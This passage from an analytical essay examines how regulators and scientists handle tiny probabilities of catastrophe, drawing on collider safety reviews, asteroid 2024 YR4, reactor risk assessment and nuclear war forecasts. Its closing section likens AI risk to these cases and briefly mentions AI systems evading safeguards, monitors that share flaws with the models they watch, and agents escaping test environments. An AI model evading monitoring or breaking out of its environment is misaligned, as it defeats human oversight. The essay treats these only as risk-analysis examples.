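The last figure is about 10^-12 a year. The same guidance put the broadly acceptable level 100 times lower, which would be about 10^-14.

It would be a mistake to treat this as a safety standard for AI. HSE warns that its limit may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the accident for which HSE set it. HSE's limit also applies to one site at a time, whereas many companies in several countries develop AI. Extending it to extinction assumes that the tolerable probability falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. The natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid, perhaps one in a billion a year, is about 1,000 times higher than the resulting limit.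 The table does suggest, though, that regulators who tolerate a one-in-a-million yearly risk of one person dying would not tolerate the same risk of everybody dying at once, which would be 800,000 times higher than the limit for extinction.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had done a similar calculation with British rules on radioactive waste, which aim to keep the risk to small groups of people near a disposal site below one in a million a year. He calculates that extending these rules to the whole population implies a limit of about 10^-15 a year, or 10^-22 if future generations count too. He concedes that these limits leave out the benefits of taking a risk and may therefore be too strict. The answers range from 10^-12 to 10^-22 depending on which rule one extends and whose lives one counts, so none of them deserves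 much confidence.

HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that is Pascalian reasoning.

### Bombs and colliders

A limit of 10^-12 is useful only if somebody can show that a risk is below it. Physicists have tried to do this for experiments that might conceivably destroy the world.

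In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An analysis by Emil Konopinski and two colleagues gave convincing physical reasons why it could not. But Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With more than two billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of over 6,000 lives.

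Kent could find no such probability in the analysis, nor any result from which Compton could have derived one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The analysis did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than it had allowed for, and it recommended further work.

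Around 1999, there were similar fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States might conceivably create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also had evidence from nature, because cosmic rays cause comparable collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years.

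One review used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years. On some assumptions the bound was about one in 10,000, which the reviewers said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used observations of supernovae to get a bound of two in 100 million over the ten years. It then concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. This was a mistake about units, because over a run that long the same bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth.

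With six billion people alive at the time, the CERN group's bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's arithmetic is sound, but 120 is an upper limit, and as he says, the evidence is consistent with a true risk of zero.

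### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

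One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The CERN group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

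The case for RHIC did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. But when they corrected for this, they got a bound of 10^-12 a year, lower than the CERN group's, so the gap in the argument didn't mean its conclusion was wrong.

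The weakest part of the method is the estimate of P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and in their example they suppose that it is one in 1,000. If it were one in a billion, the total would stay at about one in a billion. So the formula shows that a report can't establish a risk of one in a billion by calculation alone, but not that the real risk is one in a million.

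Ord and colleagues' method applies only where there is some specific reason for concern, so it doesn't forbid every act that can't be proven safe. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they argue that with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. Where there is no specific reason for concern, it may be better to treat the probability as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* recommends this for some very improbable outcomes, because the evidence is too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another.

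Several independent arguments can also reduce the chance of error. The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones without destroying the Earth. If that argument failed too, the survival of dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Together, these arguments are much stronger than any one alone. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the safety case, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40. The arguments can't support that figure, because no one can be that sure of having made no mistake.

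Model error matters much less at the probabilities that people like Hubinger give. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It matters more for someone who claims that the risk from AI is far below one in a million. If she has a 1% chance of being wrong about that, and there is a 1% chance of catastrophe if she is, the risk is at least one in 10,000. But she can dispute the second 1%, and the formula doesn't help determine what that number should be.

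Kent recalls that colleagues in the collider dispute resisted even the elementary point that a risk should be judged by its impact as well as its probability. But in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) also warns that many minute probabilities with enormous stakes could overwhelm rational decision-making. He thinks that before people act on probability times impact, they need a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses for which the product is as large or larger. The collider reviews gave only upper bounds on the probability, and allowing for model error raises those bounds but doesn't supply a lower bound.

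Kent's own proposal is a hard test for these conditions. He thinks physics beyond quantum theory might make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful, and that it would be safer for humans to discover it before AI does. He gives a 1% credence that one such kind of physics, a new form of measurement, will have this effect in the medium term. He says that even credences 1,000 times smaller would justify the research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging requires a drastic discount. That smaller credence, one in 100,000, is still above Lewis's line, but it is a credence in a scientific possibility. The chance that a given research programme finds the new physics before AI does and makes AI safer as a result must be lower, and Kent doesn't estimate how much lower.

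## How do asteroid planners act on small probabilities?

Asteroid planners can estimate much of their risk by counting impacts, which the physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven could not do. Small asteroids often hit the atmosphere, where satellites record the flashes and ground stations record the low-frequency sound. Western University's *Impact hazard* describes how researchers used such records to calculate the standard impact rate for metre-sized objects. The 2013 airburst over Chelyabinsk, Russia, had the force of 500 kilotons of TNT and broke windows. The researchers estimate that a similar airburst happens somewhere on Earth about once in 600 years.

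Large impacts are too rare to count, so astronomers estimate their rate by counting asteroids and correcting for the ones telescopes miss. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to the Earth's), estimates that about 830 are wider than 1 km and about 20,000 are wider than 140 m. Multiplying these numbers by the average chance that one such object hits the Earth, roughly one in 500 million a year, gives the impact rate.

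| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 m | 1,000 to 5,000 years | 2% to 10% |
| over 140 m | 20,000 years | 0.5% |
| over 1 km | 640,000 years | about 1 in 6,400 |
| about 10 km | 100 million years | 1 in a million |

The middle rows come from *NEOMOD 3*. The 10 km figure and the shorter interval for 50 m come from Popular Science's *Yes, a killer asteroid could hit Earth*. The 5,000-year figure comes from *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a NASA scientist's slides about an asteroid then thought to be 40 to 90 m wide. Estimates for 140 m also differ. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) implies one impact every 11,000 years. These estimates differ by a factor of two to five, but they concern a kind of event that is known to have happened before.

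A known asteroid also has its own impact probability. Astronomers fit an orbit to its measured positions, generate many slightly different orbits that also fit, and calculate where each one leads. The share that hits the Earth is the impact probability. According to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered*, almost 2,000 known asteroids have some chance of hitting the Earth within a century, typically much less than 1%. The agency usually responds to these chances by continuing to recalculate them.

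### Rules agreed in advance

Two international groups, both set up on a United Nations recommendation, decide when to do more. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together people who observe asteroids and compute their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could send a spacecraft. In 2017 they agreed on three thresholds, which SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out:

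| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | no limit |
| Preparation on the ground begins | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

SMPAG explains the 1% as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late, and as a number that governments and individuals can understand. It chose 20 m because the Chelyabinsk asteroid, only about 18 m across, had done a surprising amount of damage.

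These rules don't come from an expected-value calculation. Taken literally, they require a warning about a 1.1% chance of an impact by a 15 m asteroid but not about a 0.9% chance of an impact by a 10 km one. Planners would warn about the second too, so the thresholds make sense only as the points at which formal steps become mandatory.

The Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worried to be, takes account of both the probability and the size of a collision. It runs from 0, for no real hazard, to 10, for a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Asteroids reach level 1 a few times a year and usually turn out to pose no hazard. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on archival telescope images, gives the example of 2025 FA22, an asteroid about 100 m wide that reached level 1 with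 a one-in-8,300 chance of impact before further observations ruled out a collision.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, and by 29 December 2024 the asteroid was at level 1 on the Torino scale of impact hazard.

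The probability kept rising. According to Farnocchia's slides, it was about 0.5% when NASA and ESA staff met on 21 January 2025. Over the next two days, the three centres that calculate impact probabilities (NASA's, ESA's and the Italian service NEODyS) compared their data and methods. They agreed that their estimates could differ slightly but should all cross 1% at the same time. The estimates did so on 27 January, and the asteroid went to level 3.

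IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) followed two days later and was the first such notification sent to UN member states. It gave a 1.3% chance of impact somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific through Africa to South Asia, with blast damage up to 50 km from the site. IAWN said the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

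SMPAG met on 31 January. The probability was above its threshold, but the size estimate of 40 to 90 m extended both below and above the 50 m threshold, and the group decided it was too early to act. It met again on 5 February, when the probability was 1.6%, and still thought it premature to recommend any mission. It planned to reconsider by early May, when the asteroid would be fading from view. ESA (2025) explained that SMPAG would send a recommendation to the UN's space office if the risk was still above 1% and the estimated size above 50 m.

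Meanwhile, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues remeasured the earliest images and found another from 25 December in the survey's archive, as they report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). As the asteroid receded, observers needed larger and larger telescopes to see it, and IAWN helped them share the scarce time on those telescopes. A full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February.

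The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, a record for any asteroid wider than 30 m. Data from some of the world's largest telescopes then brought ESA's figure down from 2.8% to 1.4% to 0.16% in a couple of days. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the alert on 24 February with the probability at 0.004%. On 8 March, the centres formally excluded a 2032 impact, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

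### Why the probability rose before it fell

If the asteroid is equally likely to cross any point on a line 1.28 million km long, and the Earth, about 12,800 km wide, is on that line, the chance of a hit is 12,800 divided by 1.28 million, or 1%. If new observations shorten the line to about 425,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. The chance keeps climbing towards 100% as further observations shorten the line, unless the Earth falls outside it, in which case the chance drops to zero. Real calculations use a bell curve instead of an even spread, but the effect is the same.

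One reader of ESA's updates made the natural mistake of extrapolating the rise, and worried that the chance would pass 50%. Suppose 300 asteroids each have a 1% chance of hitting, so about three will hit. If better data raise the chance to 3% for 100 of them and cut it to zero for the other 200, the expected number of hits is still three. A rise from 1% to 3% is bad news about an asteroid, but it doesn't make a further rise more likely than the 3% already implies.

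Farnocchia's team simulated how the probability might change as observations came in. It would probably drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it rose above 20%. His slides also include a rough test of whether such alarms are believable. If asteroids of this size hit about every 5,000 years, and one in every hundred 1% alarms is a real impact, there should be a 1% alarm about every 50 years. If alarms came every few months, something would be wrong with the calculations. The test is weak because alarms are rare, but it connects the probability for one asteroid to a frequency that astronomers estimated separately.

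### How astronomers settled the question of the Moon

Once Earth was safe, 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, which could have endangered satellites and people working on or near the Moon. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) records a decision that impacts beyond Earth need no formal alert, although a threat to people there might justify one. Ground telescopes would not see the asteroid again until 2028, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could observe it.

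de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give enough detail to follow the calculation. They describe the asteroid's 2032 path by its position along a line with the Earth at zero. Before the new images, the best estimate was 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to cross between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has about 4% of its area in that strip.

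The Webb images moved the estimate to 280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km, which put the strip almost 28 standard deviations away. If the new estimate had fallen in the middle of the strip instead, the chance of a Moon impact would have risen to more than 90%. NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface.

As with the collider calculations, the main remaining worry was a mistake in the analysis. To guard against this, the team had three groups measure the images with different methods, and the positions they found agreed. The team also checked that the Yarkovsky effect, a slow drift caused by sunlight, would widen the uncertainty by only about 5%.

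### Searching for asteroids nobody has found

Governments also pay for searches when no known asteroid is a threat. In 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every object wider than 1 km that crosses the Earth's orbit, and in 1998 NASA set up an office to do it (SpaceRef's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* reproduces the history). The chance of an impact by an object that large is about 1.6 in a million per year. That is barely above the level at which Lewis says nobody should raise the worry about Pascal's mugging, though the chance per century is well above it. Such an impact would be a global disaster, and searching for the objects was cheap by comparison.

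In 2005 Congress extended the goal to finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 m by 2020. NASA missed that goal, and the astronomer Amy Mainzer told a House hearing that the telescopes had not been sensitive enough, according to Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. Estimates of the share found so far range from 36% in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) to about 46% in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*.

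NASA's remedy is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope whose launch was planned for autumn 2027, according to IAWN in February 2025. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the telescope would probably need 10 to 12 years of operation to reach the 90% goal, which would be almost two decades after the deadline. The inspector general credits NASA with making progress with limited funding, but warns that gaps in staffing and resources could hold back its longer-term plans. So a well-supported probability and a legal mandate did not guarantee enough money.

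Asteroid surveys mostly show that particular asteroids will miss Earth, which lowers the estimated risk without saving anybody. A survey saves lives only when it finds an asteroid that will hit, early enough for people to deflect it or get out of the way. NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid, which cut the time Dimorphos takes to orbit its larger companion by about half an hour. *New Planetary Defense Strategy Outlines Key U.S. Government Goals* (Daniels and Riikonen, 2023) calls this the first demonstration that people can alter an asteroid's orbit. One success doesn't show that a mission would work against any asteroid at short notice, but it makes the benefit of early warning much less speculative.

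The expected harm from asteroid impacts is large enough to justify substantial spending. When surveys had found about three quarters of the 1 km asteroids, Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* put the average toll at 1,000 deaths a year. Even at $1 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If a search and a means of deflection together prevented a tenth of that loss, they would be worth $100 million a year. The toll from undiscovered asteroids should be lower now, because surveys have found roughly 90% of the 1 km objects. This calculation doesn't rely on counting septillions of future people, though almost all of the average toll comes from impacts that happen once in hundreds of thousands of years.

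### When waiting is cheap

SMPAG did not hold back in February 2025 because it thought 1.6% was negligible. It had almost eight years before the possible impact, and a few more weeks of observation were likely to settle the matter. Watching an asteroid costs little and restricts nobody, and each good measurement brings the estimate closer to a definite yes or no. (Critics of AI forecasts argue that AI offers nothing comparable.)

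Waiting would have looked much worse if the asteroid had faded from view with the probability still at a level such as 5%. Based on his simulations, Farnocchia called the chance of this kind of outcome non-negligible. Ground telescopes could not have observed the asteroid again until June 2028, four and a half years before the impact date, and a deflection mission might have needed most of that time. Astronomers had applied for time on Webb while the Earth was still at risk, partly to shorten the gap in observations. If Webb had not settled the question, the space agencies would have had to choose between starting an expensive mission to deflect an asteroid that would probably miss and waiting until it might be too late to deflect it.

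## How do nuclear safety and nuclear war planning treat rare disasters?

Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from smaller failures that happen more often, such as pumps that don't start. They do this because there have been very few meltdowns, and they have nothing like the population of asteroids that astronomers survey to estimate the risk of an impact. Nobody has found a comparable way to calculate the risk of nuclear war, so those estimates mostly come from asking people.

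### Three pumps

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the accidents that could happen at a plant and estimate how likely each one is and what it would do. They usually draw diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works back to the broken parts that could cause it.

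Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every ten years. Three backup pumps can then cool the core, and any one of them is enough. Each pump fails to start once in 100 tries. The core overheats only if all three fail, so the fault tree multiplies their probabilities:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

With one power cut every ten years, that means core damage about once in 10 million years.

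The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a flood in the room they share or a mistake the maintenance crew repeated on each one. Each pump still fails once in 100 tries, but once in 1,000 tries the shared cause stops all three. The chance of three separate failures at once is negligible by comparison, so core damage now happens about once in 10,000 years, 1,000 times as often as in the first calculation. Adding a fourth pump of the same kind in the same room would barely reduce that risk.

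Engineers call this common-cause failure. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of a whole plant in this way. Its results implied about one core damage accident every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. Fierce criticism of the calculations led the NRC to appoint a review committee in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote about Pascalian probabilities).

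Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reviewed an earlier reactor safety study. They found its method sound but couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain only that it had greatly understated its margins of error. The study made reactors look too dangerous by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and too safe by handling common-cause failures badly. The committee was also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

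Consultants on the industry's side argued in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12. But they too thought its error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

The NRC accepted the committee's findings and, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It also told its staff to use the method cautiously. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official NRC history, probabilistic risk assessment was dead for two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

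During that accident a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators' mistakes made the loss much worse. The 1975 study had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis's committee complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The study's estimate of the overall probability was unreliable, but its list of the most likely ways for a reactor to fail was good enough that the NRC should have acted on it.

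### How the regulator uses the numbers

The NRC's 1986 safety goals compare nuclear risk with the risks people already face. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to either the average neighbour's risk of prompt death or the local population's risk of dying of cancer. These effects are hard to calculate, so the staff instead use the frequency of core damage and the frequency of large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take protective action. NRC (1997) gives a target for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

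The NRC treats its safety goals as aims rather than limits. The commission also judged risk calculations too uncertain for numerical targets to serve as licensing requirements. The staff therefore consider not only calculated risk but also whether a plant has several layers of protection and wide safety margins. These precautions are useful even if the calculated probability is wrong.

When a plant's owner proposes a change, the NRC looks at the plant's existing core damage frequency and at how much the change would add to it. Its benchmark for a small increase is one in a million per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues point out that the estimated increase is less sensitive to many modelling errors than the estimated frequency before or after the change, because the same errors affect both frequencies.

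Risk assessments have led to both stricter and looser rules. In 1988, after assessments showed how dangerous a complete power failure could be, the NRC required plants to be able to survive one for a specified time. It later relaxed some rules on combustible gas because assessments showed they would not help in the accidents that mattered most. Before imposing a new requirement on existing plants, the NRC puts a money value on the harm the requirement would prevent and compares this with the cost.

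Since 2025 the NRC has been overhauling its licensing to carry out presidential executive orders and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up approval of new reactors. Its chairman, David Wright, said the aim for 2026 was to reach decisions safely but faster and with fewer resources. The agency finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower within 18 months.

### Calculations and the accident record

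The calculated frequency of core damage at 61 American reactors ranges from four in a million to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about one in 20,000. Siu and colleagues derive a higher worldwide rate, about one in 2,600, from six core damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years. If all those reactors had been as safe as the median American plant is now calculated to be, we would expect fewer than one such accident.

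The American record fits the calculations better. Three Mile Island is the only core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American plants of the current general type. At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 17%, so a single accident is weak evidence that the calculated rate is too low.

The observed rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate it. One analyst included experimental reactors, another counted Fukushima as one accident instead of three, and a third looked separately at American plants away from the coast. Published estimates based on much the same history range from one in 10,000 to one in 500 per reactor-year.

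Siu and colleagues at the NRC object that global averages mix different designs, sites and regulators, and ignore the improvements that followed each accident. The objection is fair, but accepting it makes the lower calculated figures very hard to test. At those rates the whole American fleet would have about one core damage accident every 200 years, and engineers will have changed or replaced the plants long before then. The calculations' error ranges typically span a factor of ten or more, and even these ranges usually leave out mistakes in the models and accidents that nobody thought of.

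### Turning near misses into probabilities

Reactor operators have far more near misses than accidents, and the NRC has used them to estimate risk since 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. For an event such as a power cut, analysts calculate the probability that it would have damaged the core, given which equipment failed and which still worked. For a fault that went undetected, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events.

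In the pump example, the same near miss can be a minor incident or a very narrow escape, depending on the model of pump failure. Suppose the power fails and the first pump doesn't start. If pumps fail independently, the chance that the other two also fail is one in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance is about one in ten.

The NRC found ten precursors in 2024, most of them among the 165 event reports that plants had filed (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). In July a reactor at South Texas lost its outside power, shut down automatically and started its emergency generators. The chance that this would have led to core damage was about four in a million. The NRC rated the risk as very low in an incident at Watts Bar in Tennessee that sounds more alarming. An operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one cooling system while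 its twin was out of service for maintenance, then reopened the valve four minutes later.

Between 2015 and 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten years since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried almost 70 times as much risk as one of the others, so simply counting near misses can badly mislead people about how safe an industry is.

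### Asking people about nuclear war

Engineers have measured how often pumps fail, but there are no comparable measurements of how often leaders misread a warning or lose control of a crisis. Leaders also adapt to what their opponents do. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies review that Congress requested, describes seven ways a nuclear war could start, including a preventive attack, the escalation of a smaller war, and an accident. It concludes that past cases are too rare to estimate the probability directly, and that expert judgement is often the only evidence available.

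The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the largest survey of such judgements, covering nuclear policy experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and the public. Respondents estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*).

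| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over the period, the experts' median is about one in 400 a year and the superforecasters' about one in 2,000.

The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours each on the task. Even so, a third of them gave at least one answer that the researchers had to drop because it contradicted the same person's other answers or written reasons. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next one to six months, so their record is little evidence of how accurately they can forecast 2045.

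Individual estimates can differ far more than these medians. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon over the following month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. A Londoner could reasonably leave town over the higher risk, but the lower one would not be worth considering.

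The groups in the institute's survey agreed much more closely about remedies. The median expert thought six policies together would cut the risk by 50%, and the median superforecaster said 42%. This fits the National Academies' suggestion that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. But a government can't work out how much to spend from a relative figure alone, because halving a 5% risk prevents five times as much expected harm as halving a 1% risk.

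The survey's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit of promoting one of the six policies, a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Experts thought the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, and that giving a nonprofit $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of its adoption from 15% to 25%. Multiplying the 5% baseline risk by one quarter and by the extra ten percentage points gives a reduction of one in 800 in the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the grant would save 12,500 lives in expectation, at $40,000 a life. The superforecasters' figures (a 1% baseline, a 15% cut in risk and an eight-point rise in the chance of adoption) give a reduction of about one in 8,000, at roughly $400,000 a life.

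Multiplying medians like this is crude, and all the inputs are guesses. But although the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of ten, the campaign looks worth its cost on either set. Neither result depends on astronomical stakes or a probability anywhere near as small as the mugger's.

### What near misses say about war

In March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan, according to the National Academies. Pakistan did not retaliate. The incident shows that one nuclear-armed country can fire a missile into another by mistake, but not how close the two came to war. To calculate that, as the NRC calculates how close a reactor came to an accident, someone would need to know how often a government in Pakistan's position would strike back.

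Surviving many such incidents would also be weak evidence of how likely each one was to start a nuclear war. If there had been 20, the chance of surviving them all would be 82% if each had a 1% chance of starting a war, and 99.8% if each had a one-in-10,000 chance. Survival is likely in both cases, so it does little to distinguish between two probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence against high annual probabilities than against low ones. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 5% a year, the chance of 80 years without one would be less than 2%. At 1% a year it would be about 45%, so the record can't rule that out, and it is even less useful for telling whether the true figure is one in 400 or one in 2,000.

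Forecasters disagree about how much accidents matter partly because the word "accident" covers different things. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, participants gave a 0.35% chance of full-scale nuclear war that year and thought that an accident or a false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation. Williams and colleagues separated mistaken launches from accidental explosions. The median expert would triple their estimate of catastrophe if they knew that a country was going to launch nuclear weapons by 2030 because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. An accidental explosion that no leader had ordered would leave the median estimate unchanged. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their estimate after such an explosion because it might frighten governments into taking more care.

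### Acting without an agreed number

Governments have spent heavily on reducing the danger of nuclear war without agreeing how likely it is. A National Academies committee that examined the US government's methods found that many official analyses address parts of the problem but few consider the overall risk. Arms control went ahead anyway, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% from its Cold War peak, to about 13,000 weapons. States have also agreed to notify each other of missile launches and set up direct lines between leaders. These measures cost little and make sense at any of the probabilities in the institute's survey.

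Policies that cost little may still not be adopted. Besides the communications network, the survey's most popular policy was for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards against accidental or mistaken use. The median expert gave each of these two policies only a 15% chance of adoption.

Governments also rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a devastating response. The threat works only if the other side believes it might be carried out. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use small nuclear weapons against an invading Indian army, and India threatens to answer any use of nuclear weapons with a full strategic strike. Both threats are meant to prevent war, but if both countries carried them out, a border conflict could turn into a nuclear exchange.

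A country that relies on deterrence therefore accepts a small chance of catastrophe every year, and Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that this risk accumulates. At the experts' median yearly rate, the chance over a century would be about 22%. That rate is also more than two million times HSE's limit for industrial accidents, if that limit were extended to 10 million deaths.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that disarming has its own risks, since a country without nuclear weapons might be attacked or blackmailed by one that kept them. Both policies could end in disaster, so the size of the disaster alone doesn't settle which is better. People also have to compare the probabilities, even though they can only estimate them roughly.

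### Which of the two AI resembles

Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is more like estimating the risk of nuclear war than that of a reactor accident. There are no past cases to count, and the outcome depends on how rival companies and governments respond to one another. The best-known probabilities for both risks come from asking people, sometimes in surveys by the same institute. An AI system might also find its way around a safeguard, as a human adversary would. AI risk is harder to estimate than nuclear war risk in one respect, because physicists know in detail what a nuclear explosion does, whereas people disagree about how AI could kill everyone or whether it could.

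Some parts of the problem are more like reactor safety. A company can measure how often its model attempts something forbidden, how often a monitoring system misses the attempt and how often the barriers around the model fail, then combine these rates in a fault tree. But if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, one flaw may cause both to fail, and multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake of treating the three pumps as independent. Incidents in which AI agents break out of test environments could serve as precursors, but to estimate the probability of catastrophe from one, analysts would need to know what else had to go wrong and how likely that was.

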